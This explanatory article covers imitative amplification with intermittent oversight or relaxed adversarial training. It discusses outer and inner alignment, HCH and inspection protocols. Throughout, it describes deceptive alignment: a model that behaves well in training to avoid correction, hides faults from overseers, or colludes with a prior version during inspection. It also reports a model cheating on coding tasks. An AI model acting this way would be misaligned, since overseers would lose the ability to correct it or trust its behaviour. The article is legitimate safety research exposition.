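# Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight or relaxed adversarial training

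## The training method, the risk it leaves, and the four tests

Imitative amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for the people supervising it. A human answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to imitate those answers, and the human then uses the improved model to answer harder questions. The method belongs to a family of schemes called iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and others developed at OpenAI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) combined it with a safeguard in which the human, with a model's help, inspects the model being trained for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour. He described two versions of the safeguard, intermittent oversight and relaxed adversarial training.

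### Supervising answers that nobody can check

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In Go, a program can count the score, and in image labelling, a person can supply the right label. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough of them to judge someone else's attempt. In practice, developers use a proxy they can measure, but it often fails once a system gets good at increasing it. For instance, users' reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit fairly well until a system learns to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

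Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model on people's judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be poor. Training on how real transit systems turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new data point. With amplification, a person splits the question up, asking one copy of the model which design is more useful, another which costs less, and a third what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost then involves finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost, which a fairly modest model might manage. The person weighs the answers and gives a verdict.

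That last step involves value judgments, such as what kinds of risk are acceptable. The model learns these judgments along with the facts because it trains on the person's final answer. If the training works, the model can later give a similar verdict in one step, and the person can use it to help with a larger problem.

All of this rests on two assumptions set out in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). First, a person must be able to break any piece of the task into clear smaller pieces, even if they can't do or judge the whole task. Second, a person must be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The teamwork can be inefficient, because if ten copies of the model working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, their answer is still worth imitating.

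The 2018 experiments tested little of this. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph, and a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, so the procedure can work without those answers, at least on toy problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up messy real problems.

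### What good answers in training leave open

Suppose the splitting does work, and the model's answers match the assisted human's on every training question. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps (a process called gradient descent) to reduce the loss, a number that measures error on a sample of cases. From a low loss, the developers can learn how the model behaves on cases like those, but not what computation produces the behaviour or what that computation will produce in other cases.

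In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger describes a developer who trains a model on small mazes, with a green arrow marking the end of each one, and then moves it to much larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. The model might get lost, find its way to the end as the developer hoped, or navigate expertly to the green arrow. In the last case the skill has carried over but the objective has not, leaving a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. Nobody could have predicted this from the training scores, because in the small mazes a model seeking the end and a model seeking the arrow go to the same square.

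Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named the two places where such a system can go wrong. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the objective the developers write down and what they intend. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the written objective and the one the trained model pursues. The maze example is a failure of inner alignment, because the written objective, reaching the end, was what the developer wanted.

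Strictly, their definition of inner alignment covers only models that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside them. Many useful things aren't optimisers in this sense, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger's survey states the problem more broadly, as how a training procedure can guarantee that the resulting model will be trying to do what it was trained on.

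An obvious remedy for the green arrow problem is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on more varied mazes, including some designed to make it fail. This may well work for ordinary mistakes of this kind. Deceptive alignment is harder to fix, because a deceptively aligned model behaves well in training in the expectation that good behaviour will serve some other goal later.

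Hubinger and colleagues explained it with a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner. Training rewards it for reaching the top left corner, A, but its own objective is to reach the top right corner, B, in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and the developers correct the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in a training round, the correction replaces its objective with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it avoids correction and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that understands this arrangement therefore does what its trainers want until the corrections stop. With *n* rounds after training, waiting gives the agent *n* visits to B, while going to B during training gives it one, so the incentive to wait grows the longer people use the system.

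The example builds in a good deal, and Hubinger and colleagues listed what has to be true for deceptive alignment to occur:

- The model's objective must extend across parameter updates. A model that cares only about the present round has no reason to protect its later self from correction.
- The model must be able to represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now.
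- The model must expect the threat of correction to go away eventually, because training ends or because the model itself finds a way to end it. The expectation can be mistaken and still produce the behaviour.

An inspector can check for the first condition as well as for deception itself, because a model without such a long-range objective has no motive to deceive.

The grid shows that the incentive can exist, but not how often training would produce a model that meets all three conditions. In 2019 the authors called deceptive alignment hypothetical. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger argued that training could reach it quite easily. A model that sincerely tries to do what its trainers want needs an accurate internal pointer to what that is, and gradient descent would have to tune that pointer carefully before it was useful. A deceptive model only needs to understand the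 world well enough to know that it is being trained, and it then has its own reasons to work out the training objective as exactly as it can. It wouldn't need to be certain whether training was over, since it could take a chance and misbehave some fraction of the time. But this argument depends on which changes gradient descent can easily make, and Hubinger conceded in the same interview that researchers didn't understand that very well.

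### Looking inside the model

If a deceptive model and a sincere one give the same answers throughout training, more test questions of the same kind won't tell them apart. Even tricky questions may fail if the model can recognise a test. The remaining option is to examine how the model produces its answers.

Transparency tools, also called interpretability tools, are methods for finding out what a neural network represents or computes. A network is a very large set of numbers, and training does not label them, so researchers have to work out which parts respond to what and how the parts combine. In the interview, Hubinger cited work by Chris Olah and his team at OpenAI on networks that recognise images. They found that one network identified cars using one part that detects wheels and another that detects windows, and that it looked for windows above wheels. This finding describes the procedure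 inside the network as well as its outputs. To rule out deception, an inspector would need similar findings about objectives and plans, which are very different from wheels and windows. In 2020 Hubinger still described models as black boxes that nobody fully understood.

Inspecting a model's internal workings is also difficult. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting models by their internal workings instead of by performance alone, but judged that the transparency methods of the time were not good enough. They also worried that the inspecting process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. An inspector that good might itself be the product of training, in which case it would need inspection too. This is a reason to combine inspection with amplification. In a footnote, they suggested that iterated amplification might solve the problem because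 it strengthens both the model and the human who consults it, so the inspector's abilities grow along with the model's.

### The 2020 survey and its four tests

Hubinger, then a research fellow at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his survey as a forum post in May 2020 and as a paper that December. He thought earlier writing had mostly examined one proposal at a time and had concentrated on outer alignment. So he set out eleven proposals, each with one part meant to secure outer alignment and another meant to secure inner alignment, and asked the same questions about all of them. Five use some form of amplification. Others take quite different approaches, such as "microscope AI", in which people study what a predictive model has learned and never use it as an agent. He left out plans that didn't involve building advanced AI with machine learning, such as an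 international agreement not to build it.

In both versions that use imitative amplification, the inspector, whom Hubinger calls the overseer, is a human helped by a model. Under intermittent oversight, the overseer periodically checks the model being trained, while relaxed adversarial training adds the overseer's estimate of the danger to the loss that training reduces.

Hubinger warned readers that each proposal was his own version, which its originators might not endorse. Christiano and colleagues did train their amplification model to imitate, but they suspected that many important applications would instead have the model maximise a reward learned from the assisted human. A verdict on Hubinger's version therefore may not apply to theirs. Hubinger also wasn't a neutral judge, since in the interview he named imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training as the proposal he worked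 on most and was probably most optimistic about.

His first test, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that did perfectly on the training objective. Passing means that the objective is safe to aim for, even if training never achieves it. For imitative amplification, a perfect model would imitate HCH, an unbounded tree of humans consulting one another, so the result depends on whether HCH is safe. One reader of the forum post doubted that it made sense to examine perfect performance. For almost any loss function, the reader said, the best possible policy in the real world is arguably to tamper with the loss so that it always reads zero, and this may have little to do with how actual models behave.

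A proposal passes the inner alignment test if the trained model pursues the training objective, even on questions unlike any it has seen. Hubinger sets a high bar by asking for a guarantee of this. He calls all four tests necessary to any account of how to build safe advanced AI, but he doesn't apply them as a strict checklist. For example, he judged that a proposal to train models purely on science and engineering problems probably fails on outer alignment but might still be safe if the inner alignment technique kept training away from the dangerous optimum.

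The other two tests are about whether anyone would use the method. They matter because doing nothing causes no catastrophe, but it also doesn't change anyone else's AI projects. Hubinger wanted proposals that reduce the overall danger, for example by showing other developers how to build AI safely or by producing a system that can help with further safety research. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. This depends on the size of the lead and on the resources the rivals' methods require, so a procedure that passes now could fail later without changing. A method is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI to do. If a method is performance-competitive but not training-competitive, it would produce a useful system too late.

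Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether these last two tests are separate. One argued that more training always improves performance, so a system that isn't good enough just hasn't trained for long enough, and all that matters is how much each unit of training improves it. Another replied that most training setups eventually stop improving, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and then need a better algorithm. The first reader accepted this for a single model but not for a series of similar ones, since GPT-3 had presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and performed better as a result. Another point raised was that a developer pays for training once, whereas weak performance remains a drawback for as long as the system is in use.

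The case for two separate tests looks fairly strong for imitative amplification. The training target depends on what humans can achieve by splitting up questions and consulting one another. If some problems need a flash of insight that splitting can't reproduce, an example Hubinger raises, then a bigger budget only produces a closer imitation of people who can't solve them. The objection is stronger for problems that people can solve by splitting them up. A developer with a fixed budget who spends part of it on inspection has less left for the model, and the same expense could result in either slower training or a weaker final system.

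## The imitation loop and what it would produce if training were perfect

Both versions of the safeguard are added to the same training loop. Hubinger builds this loop from the amplification operator, Amp(M), in which a human answers a question after consulting a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to give the same answers as Amp(M).

### One round of training

M changes with every training step, so the developers keep a fixed copy for people to consult while they write the training answers. This copy is the target model. A round then has four steps:

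1. Freeze a copy of the current model to serve as the target model.
2. Have people answer questions with the target model's help, and record each question with its final answer.
3. Train M to give those answers directly from the questions.
4. Make the newly trained M the target model and start again.

At the start, the target model M is useless, so people can answer only the questions they could have answered alone, and M learns to copy these easy answers. In the next round, people can hand the easy parts of harder questions to M, so their answers improve a little, and M learns to copy those.

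In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a running average of the model's recent versions as the target, instead of replacing the target in separate steps. The average covered about 1,000 batches of training data, and they used it because early trials suggested that it made training more stable. Hubinger wants an inspection whenever the target changes, so developers who let the target change gradually would have to choose when to inspect.

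Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to include the sub-questions people will ask along the way, as well as the questions the developers care about. Suppose someone assessing a transit plan asks the target model, M, about tunnelling costs, and M has never trained on anything similar. M gives a poor answer. If the person doesn't notice, the error goes into the next round's training data.

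Hubinger notes that M can save human time by taking the human's place for a fixed fraction of the questions, or more often when M is more confident. He regards the result as effectively the same procedure. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict which sub-question the human would ask next and what final answer the human would give, then used that network to generate the training data. With either substitute, the data includes its mistakes about what a person would have done. If the developers go by M's confidence, they also won't send a person the questions on which M is confidently wrong.

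### From one person to a tree of people

If every person asks exactly five sub-questions and M learns to copy its target perfectly in each round, M comes to imitate a rapidly growing group of people.

| Round | What M learns to imitate | People in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with no useful help | 1 |
| 2 | One person consulting the round 1 model five times | 6 |
| 3 | One person consulting the round 2 model five times | 31 |
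| 4 | One person consulting the round 3 model five times | 156 |
| 5 | One person consulting the round 4 model five times | 781 |

Each number is one more than five times the number above it. After round 5, M gives the answer that a tree of 781 people would give, with one person at the top and four levels below (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). The developers never have to assemble those people, since each training answer takes one person and five calls to the target model.

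If the rounds went on forever, the tree would have no bottom. Christiano called this unbounded tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is defined recursively as a human answering a question with access to HCH. It is a fixed point of the amplification operator, a model M for which M = Amp(M), so another round of training would not change it.

No real training run can reach HCH, because Hubinger says that would take a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, and therefore infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. In practice, each copy is slightly worse than its target, and the errors build up. If a person needs five correct sub-answers, and each independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the final answer has only about a 90% chance of being correct unless the person catches the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in 2018, when accuracy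 fell slightly with each extra level of splitting.

The process may also have more than one fixed point. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that it has a single limit in theory if every sub-question is strictly simpler than the question it came from, with no loops or endless chains of sub-questions. People may not always break questions down this way. For example, a person asked whether a bridge is safe might ask the model whether engineers would approve it, while a person asked whether engineers would approve it might ask the model whether it is safe. Answering "yes" to both questions would be stable, and so would answering "no" to both, regardless of the facts about the bridge. The early models' guesses would then determine which pair of answers the process settles on.

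### Whether HCH is aligned

Hubinger's test for outer alignment concerns this ideal end point. A loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. Because the test allows for honest mistakes, HCH could pass even though the people in it will sometimes be wrong.

The word "every" creates a problem for the definition. For any model with perfect answers, one can describe another that gives the same answers and also breaks into the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models have the same loss. Hubinger responded by counting every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output. This fixes the definition, but a developer can't compute a loss over channels that nobody monitors.

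Hubinger judges a method by its optimum, even though training will never reach it, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes hard for it. A loss that works well for today's models may fail when a more capable model drives it lower. If the lowest possible loss corresponds to good behaviour, better training at least leads towards something safe. But a model that falls short of the optimum could still be deceptive or pursue the wrong goal.

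The case for imitative amplification passing is fairly simple. Its optimum is HCH, which consists entirely of humans whom the developers choose and instruct. Hubinger hopes that this means humans will do all the optimisation, with none coming from "memetic selection", in which ideas spread through the tree because people are prone to repeat them. By contrast, if the training signal is human approval, the ideal tree also contains models that optimise for that approval.

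One reader of Hubinger's forum posts wasn't reassured that HCH is made only of people, because human society is too, and it frequently does things that no single intelligent person would decide on. Selecting the individuals carefully doesn't remove this worry, which is about how they combine.

Researchers working on amplification had also described how a single bad input could spread. Someone in the tree might read a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat that turns them against the system, and then pass it on in their answers. One defence is to show each person so little text that no such message fits. But people who see so little of a problem can't use much judgment, so they have to follow rules from a manual. Enough people following simple rules can carry out any computer program without knowing what it is for, and that program might pursue something that nobody in the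 tree intended.

Hubinger's answer was to instruct people not to run arbitrary programs in this way. He also thought each person needed to see a lot of information, because he doubted the restricted version could do much. This is plausible, but showing people more information again makes it easier for a persuasive or threatening message to get through. Both designs carry a risk, and knowing that HCH consists of humans isn't enough to tell which is safer.

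Another reader pointed out that HCH is trivially easy to make safe, because the developers could instruct everyone to refuse any question except simple arithmetic. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little without saying how useful it has to be. Hubinger agreed and restated his claim to say that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. This is much weaker than saying that a useful HCH would be safe. Some tasks might require the tree to search through many possible answers for the one a person would most approve of, which would bring back the risks of training on approval. The same instructions determine how safe and how useful the tree is, so a developer can't claim the safety of a cautious HCH together with the abilities of a less restricted one.

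### Whether perfect prediction could be malign

To imitate HCH, a model has to predict what HCH would answer. In 2016 Christiano described how very good prediction might itself be dangerous. His argument starts from an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter programs, a weighting called the universal prior. As new data comes in, the predictor discards the programs that predicted it wrongly and forecasts with the rest.

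Christiano argued that some of the remaining programs might describe entire universes with intelligent inhabitants. These beings could suspect that a predictor is simulating them and using their broadcasts as forecasts. They would have a motive to broadcast accurate data for a long time, so that the predictor kept their program, and then to send one false forecast when it mattered. If the predictor were imitating a human, the false forecast would be an output that no human would produce, and the beings might choose it to bring about an AI that serves their ends.

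Hubinger used this argument in 2020 to say that microscope AI probably fails on outer alignment, but he didn't apply it to imitative amplification. A critic objected that imitation is also prediction, so either both proposals should pass or both should fail, and thought that both could pass. If optimal performance means giving the right answer to every question the model ever meets, including questions after training, an optimal model can never give a false answer. A model that predicts perfectly in training but later acts against its users isn't optimal in this sense, and its failure is one of inner alignment.

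This reply defends the outer alignment score, but it doesn't protect a developer, because nobody can check a model's answers to questions it hasn't been asked yet. A model with a perfect record so far might still be malign. Hubinger doubts the argument because it depends on a limit that no computer can reach, and a predictor with realistic computing power might not have the problem.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, object to an earlier step in the argument. The beings don't know which data the predictor has seen, so they have to guess, presumably by picking at random from worlds that are important and open to manipulation. But the predictor can then give a shorter explanation by supposing that its data comes from a random world of this kind and leaving out the beings. The beings also have to specify where in that world the data comes from, which is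 as hard for them as for the predictor. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

This seems a good reply, though it compares the lengths of the explanations by judgment, not calculation. Christiano also claims only that his argument may hold for the AI systems people end up building, and showing that something is unlikely doesn't rule it out.

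Cohen and Hutter have a simpler argument that imitation is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. The argument works best for a model that learns from records of ordinary human behaviour, and is weaker for HCH, because nobody has observed an unbounded tree of people and we can infer little about what one would do from what individuals have done.

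A more down-to-earth worry comes from how language models learn. A model trained on internet text learns to predict what the likely author would write next. In amplification, the training answers come partly from the model itself, and Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that this makes the model more likely to predict an AI author instead of a human one. That could be harmless if the model predicts where the amplification process will end up, since it may then get there sooner. But it might predict a future malign AI that is pretending to take part in the process. Each round uses a model from the round before, so one such model could corrupt all the rounds after it.

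### What a tree of people could do

Performance competitiveness also depends on HCH. People have to be able to split up tasks they can't do themselves, but Hubinger adds that this needs to hold only for the kind of people who would supply the training data, and they could be specially trained. Hubinger and colleagues note that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to become more capable than they are. In amplification, the training target can exceed the person's own ability, but only if consulting the model helps.

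Christiano and colleagues argued that it would, by analogy with human organisations, which often do much better than individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of a model have no careers to protect, and they can work one after another, which helps with tasks that people can't do in parallel. The finished model also doesn't have to solve problems by splitting them up. The tree only produces training answers, and the model may find a quicker way to reach them that treats the problem as a whole.

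This last point partly answers the worry about flashes of insight. A model can learn something like intuition if that helps it match the tree's answers, but it can't learn a solution from those answers if the tree never finds it.

### Experiments on splitting problems up

The 2018 experiments used problems that people already knew how to split into smaller ones. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gave the model a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where a given item would end up after some number of shuffles. For 20 shuffles, the program that stood in for the human asked where the item would be after 10, and then where an item starting from that position would be after another 10. The program could look up the result of a single shuffle. Training began with 8 items, and the problems grew whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

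The researchers consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each of the five tasks, while a model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Showing a model how to split a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than showing it the solutions, although the researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations than these five did. Amplification took about twice as much computing per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers.

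Later work with language models has taken splitting much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each to a separate call to a language model. Even with an error rate of one in a million per step, the system would have only about a 37% chance of finishing a million-step task without a mistake. MAKER therefore corrects errors at each step and throws out answers whose form suggests a mistake. HCH would need something similar, since it has no limit on the number of steps. But the result is weak evidence about problems where nobody knows the steps in advance.

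Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried splitting more realistic questions into subtasks, with real people answering some of them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, broke each question into subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. When its confidence was below 0.8, a person recruited online supplied an answer. The model then combined the answers into a final response. The researchers used this method on 191 questions chosen because the model was unsure of them.

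Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, by 18 points on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and by 10 points on a set of factual questions. It didn't rise on three datasets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks covered what the conversation was about but missed whether someone was being deceptive. This matters for amplification because a person who combines good answers to the wrong sub-questions can still reach a bad conclusion. The numbers are rough because the researchers used only the least certain tenth of most datasets, about 30 questions from QuALITY and 15 from Humanity's Last Exam.

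For the amplification loop to make progress, the human and model together have to do better than the model alone, so the comparison with unaided people is also not quite the right one. On the wider set of questions in the same study, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and unaided groups of people 49.9%, so a method could help people a great deal and still leave them less accurate than the model.

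A larger follow-up allows a rough version of the right comparison. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and answered those where its confidence was high. The person could edit these answers and had to supply the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved subtasks further or put together a final response for the person to review.

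With this help, the majority answer from groups of three people was right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without it. Gemini alone was right about 63.4% of the time, judging by the other figures Shi and colleagues report. The assisted groups were about one percentage point ahead of the model, a gap small enough to be chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the groups, because Gemini alone could search the web on two of the eight datasets and the version that helped people could not. Christiano and colleagues said any improvement would be enough for the loop to work, but an advantage this small would make progress slow, and mistakes in copying could wipe it out.

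The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average. People working alone were right on 36.2% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, but with its help they were right on only 21.8%. On the questions it got right, its help raised their accuracy by 11.5 points. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift when Anthropic's Sonnet offered people three answers to choose from. People seem to have accepted much of what the models gave them, including the mistakes. In an imitation loop, those mistakes would go into the training answers and M would learn them again.

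One reason may be that people did little of the splitting themselves. On one dataset of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. In Hubinger's description of Amp(M), the human chooses what to ask and decides how to use the answers. The participants also came from an online recruitment service, whereas a developer using amplification could train people for months to split questions well and notice bad answers. Neither study trained a model on the assisted answers, so both tested something close to a single use of Amp(M) rather than the loop. These studies make it harder to assume that an assisted person will reliably improve on the model, but they don't show that a trained person who controlled the splitting would fail.

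### Why both kinds of inspection get the same two scores

Hubinger gives intermittent oversight and relaxed adversarial training the same scores on outer alignment and performance competitiveness. The inspection is meant to rule out dangerous models, so if a perfect imitation of HCH can pass it, perfect training would still produce HCH in both versions, with its strengths and limitations.

This depends on an assumption, which Hubinger puts in a footnote, that some model can imitate HCH perfectly in a way that convinces the overseer it isn't catastrophic. This could be false even if HCH is perfectly safe, because every network that imitates HCH might be too complicated for the overseer to understand. Under intermittent oversight, a perfect imitator would then never pass the overseer's check. Under relaxed adversarial training, the loss would move the model away from perfect imitation and towards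 something the overseer found easier to approve. Even if the assumption holds, the two versions are equivalent only in the limit of infinite training data, and can produce quite different models with a finite amount.

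## Inspecting the model at intervals

Perfect training would produce the same model under either kind of inspection, but real training can go wrong along the way. Intermittent oversight is the simpler way to catch this because it only adds inspections and leaves the imitation loss unchanged.

### Who inspects, and what follows a failed check

Hubinger places the inspection at the end of each training round, before the target model changes. A person working with the current target, which has already passed inspection, examines M for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. If M passes, it becomes the new target. If it fails, the developers keep the old target and deal with the fault.

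M takes no part in its own inspection, because a deceptive M could steer the person away from the evidence. The target is of little use in the first rounds, so the person does most of the inspecting alone. M is also weak at that stage, so it should have little ability to hide anything.

The overseer can use transparency tools to study M's internal workings and adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make M misbehave.

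Hubinger says only that after a failed check, the developers could fix the problem or look for a new approach. Repairing M in place takes the least retraining, but it may remove the signs the overseer noticed without removing the fault. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, loses the training done since then, and starting over loses all of it. Chris Olah compared this kind of inspection to a "mulligan" in golf, a second attempt after a bad shot.

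Whichever they choose, the developers can keep the training answers from the current round, because people wrote them with the help of a model that had passed. If they later find the target itself was bad, they have to throw out those answers too.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes a similar routine without the amplification. Developers audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, the later training that shapes its behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, for example by reading training logs or running the same test on earlier checkpoints. They then rewind as far as necessary, change the training and try again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans. In a small example from its own work, Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found signs that the model was cheating on coding tasks. Adjusting the fine-tuning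 partly fixed this.

The evidence from a failed check also has to convince whoever decides whether to discard an expensive model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will probably need to see bad behaviour before they are persuaded. This is a problem for intermittent oversight, which is meant to catch a model before it behaves badly. Redwood Research adds that detection can be useful even if it persuades few people, since researchers can use it to study how to prevent or remove the problem. A developer would still benefit from deciding, before training starts, which findings are serious enough to stop it.

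### Searching back for the first bad checkpoint

In 2019 Hubinger sketched a way to go back only as far as necessary. Suppose the developers trust one checkpoint, M₀. A person helped by M₀ can reliably inspect later checkpoints for a while, but eventually the model may improve so much that it could be dangerous and still convince that person it is safe. Let *r* be the smallest number of steps after M₀ at which this deception could succeed. The developers inspect the model after *r* − 1 steps, the last point at which they can rely on the verdict.

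The fault itself may appear much earlier than this. What matters for *r* is how long the overseer remains hard to fool.

If *r* is 65, the developers can save 64 checkpoints and then inspect the last one, M₆₄. If it passes, it becomes the new trusted version and the process starts again. If it fails, the overseer looks for the first bad checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Here is the search for a fault that first appears in M₂₃:

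| Check | Checkpoint | Verdict | Where the first bad checkpoint could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M₆₄ | Bad | M₁ to M₆₄ |
| 2 | M₃₂ | Bad | M₁ to M₃₂ |
| 3 | M₁₆ | Good | M₁₇ to M₃₂ |
| 4 | M₂₄ | Bad | M₁₇ to M₂₄ |
| 5 | M₂₀ | Good | M₂₁ to M₂₄ |
| 6 | M₂₂ | Good | M₂₃ or M₂₄ |
| 7 | M₂₃ | Bad | M₂₃ |

The developers return to M₂₂ and change the training from there. They used seven inspections, one to find that something was wrong and six to locate it, instead of the 64 needed to inspect every checkpoint.

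The search assumes that a fault persists once it appears. Suppose instead that a fault is present from M₁₀ to M₂₀, disappears, and returns at M₅₀. The overseer would find M₃₂ good, ignore everything before it, and send the developers back to M₄₉. The developers would never learn that the fault had appeared earlier. If it had not returned, M₆₄ would have passed inspection, and they would have missed a warning that their training tends to produce the fault.

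A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what *r* is. It presumably depends on how fast the model is learning, how good the transparency tools are and what kind of fault is involved, so it could also change during training. If the developers assume *r* is 65 but it is actually 40, M₆₄ may already be able to fool the overseer. If it does, it passes inspection, becomes the trusted version and helps to inspect its successors, and the developers cannot tell this outcome from success.

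Such errors also accumulate. If each change of trusted version has an independent 1% chance of letting a deceptive model through, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 changes is about 63%. Inspecting more often makes each mistake less likely but requires more changes of trusted version. A developer could try to estimate *r* by deliberately training some models to be deceptive and testing how far ahead of an older overseer they can be and still get caught. The estimate would be reliable only to the extent that those models resemble ones that become deceptive without anyone intending it.

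### What the overseer can guarantee

Hubinger concludes that the method works for inner alignment if the overseer can detect deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour in M, and he gives several reasons why the overseer might fail to detect it.

The target model is part of the overseer, so the overseer is always at least as capable as the target. Hubinger told a reader of the forum post that this guarantee covers the target but not the new model, M, which could end up stronger than the target it learned from. M might learn a shortcut to an answer that took a person and the target model an hour to work out. Given the same hour, M could do things that the overseer can't follow. Hubinger thinks the method needs such shortcuts to be competitive, so the developers can't simply prevent them.

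The overseer could spend much longer on an inspection than people spend on a training answer, and could call the target model many more times. This would help, but a stronger overseer could still miss a fault if hiding faults is easier than finding them. Hubinger thinks the relative difficulty depends heavily on the transparency tools available.

The overseer also needs to catch deception as soon as it appears, because once M is deceptive, it may start to obfuscate its deception. M could become deceptive well before the next inspection, and a long training round would give it time to get better at hiding. Discussing a different proposal, Hubinger thought that an inspection after training was unlikely to catch a deceptive model. Regular inspections improve on this only if they are frequent enough to examine the model before it learns to hide its deception.

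Another reader of the forum post described how the model helping the overseer might fail at the same time as M. Suppose M suddenly works out that its goals differ from its trainers' and decides to hide this. The overseer asks the previous version to help examine M. While doing so, the previous version works out the same thing about itself and also decides to hide it. The overseer is then relying on one deceptive model to find faults in another.

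This is plausible because consecutive versions have had nearly the same training. The previous version may have passed its own inspection honestly, since it wasn't deceptive at the time. Hubinger replied that such a model already has a fault, because it behaves well only until it thinks the matter through. The overseer would therefore have to find out both what the model is doing now and what it would do with more thought or information. He agreed that this could be quite difficult.

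He proposes checking for myopia instead of looking for deception directly. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and not by the output's later consequences. It lacks the long-range objective that deception requires, so thinking for longer shouldn't make it deceptive. If the overseer can verify that every version is myopic, the versions should not become deceptive, either suddenly or together.

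If myopia is easier to verify than the absence of deception, checking for myopia instead is a gain, but nobody has shown that it is easier. The people M imitates plan ahead, so M has to represent plans and their consequences to predict what they would say. The overseer would need to tell whether M is predicting someone else's plan or following one of its own. The overseer would also have to repeat the check, since later training could make M less myopic.

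### Retraining until a model passes

A developer who retrains after every failed inspection and stops at the first pass is selecting a model by its inspection results. How strongly a pass indicates that the model is good then depends on what proportion of the candidates were good to begin with.

Suppose 10% of candidate models are good, and that good ones pass the inspection 90% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 bad ones. A third of the models that pass are therefore bad, even though the inspection catches 95% of bad models.

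A forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a similar calculation for a weaker check that 10% of bad models pass. Half of the models that pass are still bad, but the post defends retraining because the share of good models has risen from 10% to 50%. According to the post, training directly on the check's result would probably leave that share near 10%, since a bad model would learn to pass. The post also acknowledges that retraining sometimes achieves little. If only 1% of candidates are good, and they are just twice as likely as bad ones to pass, about 2% of the models that pass will be good.

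Using several checks helps a great deal if they fail independently. Two such checks, with the 90% and 5% pass rates above, would let through 81 good models and about two bad ones out of 1,000 candidates. But a model that deceives one inspector may well deceive another who uses the same tools, and then the second check adds much less.

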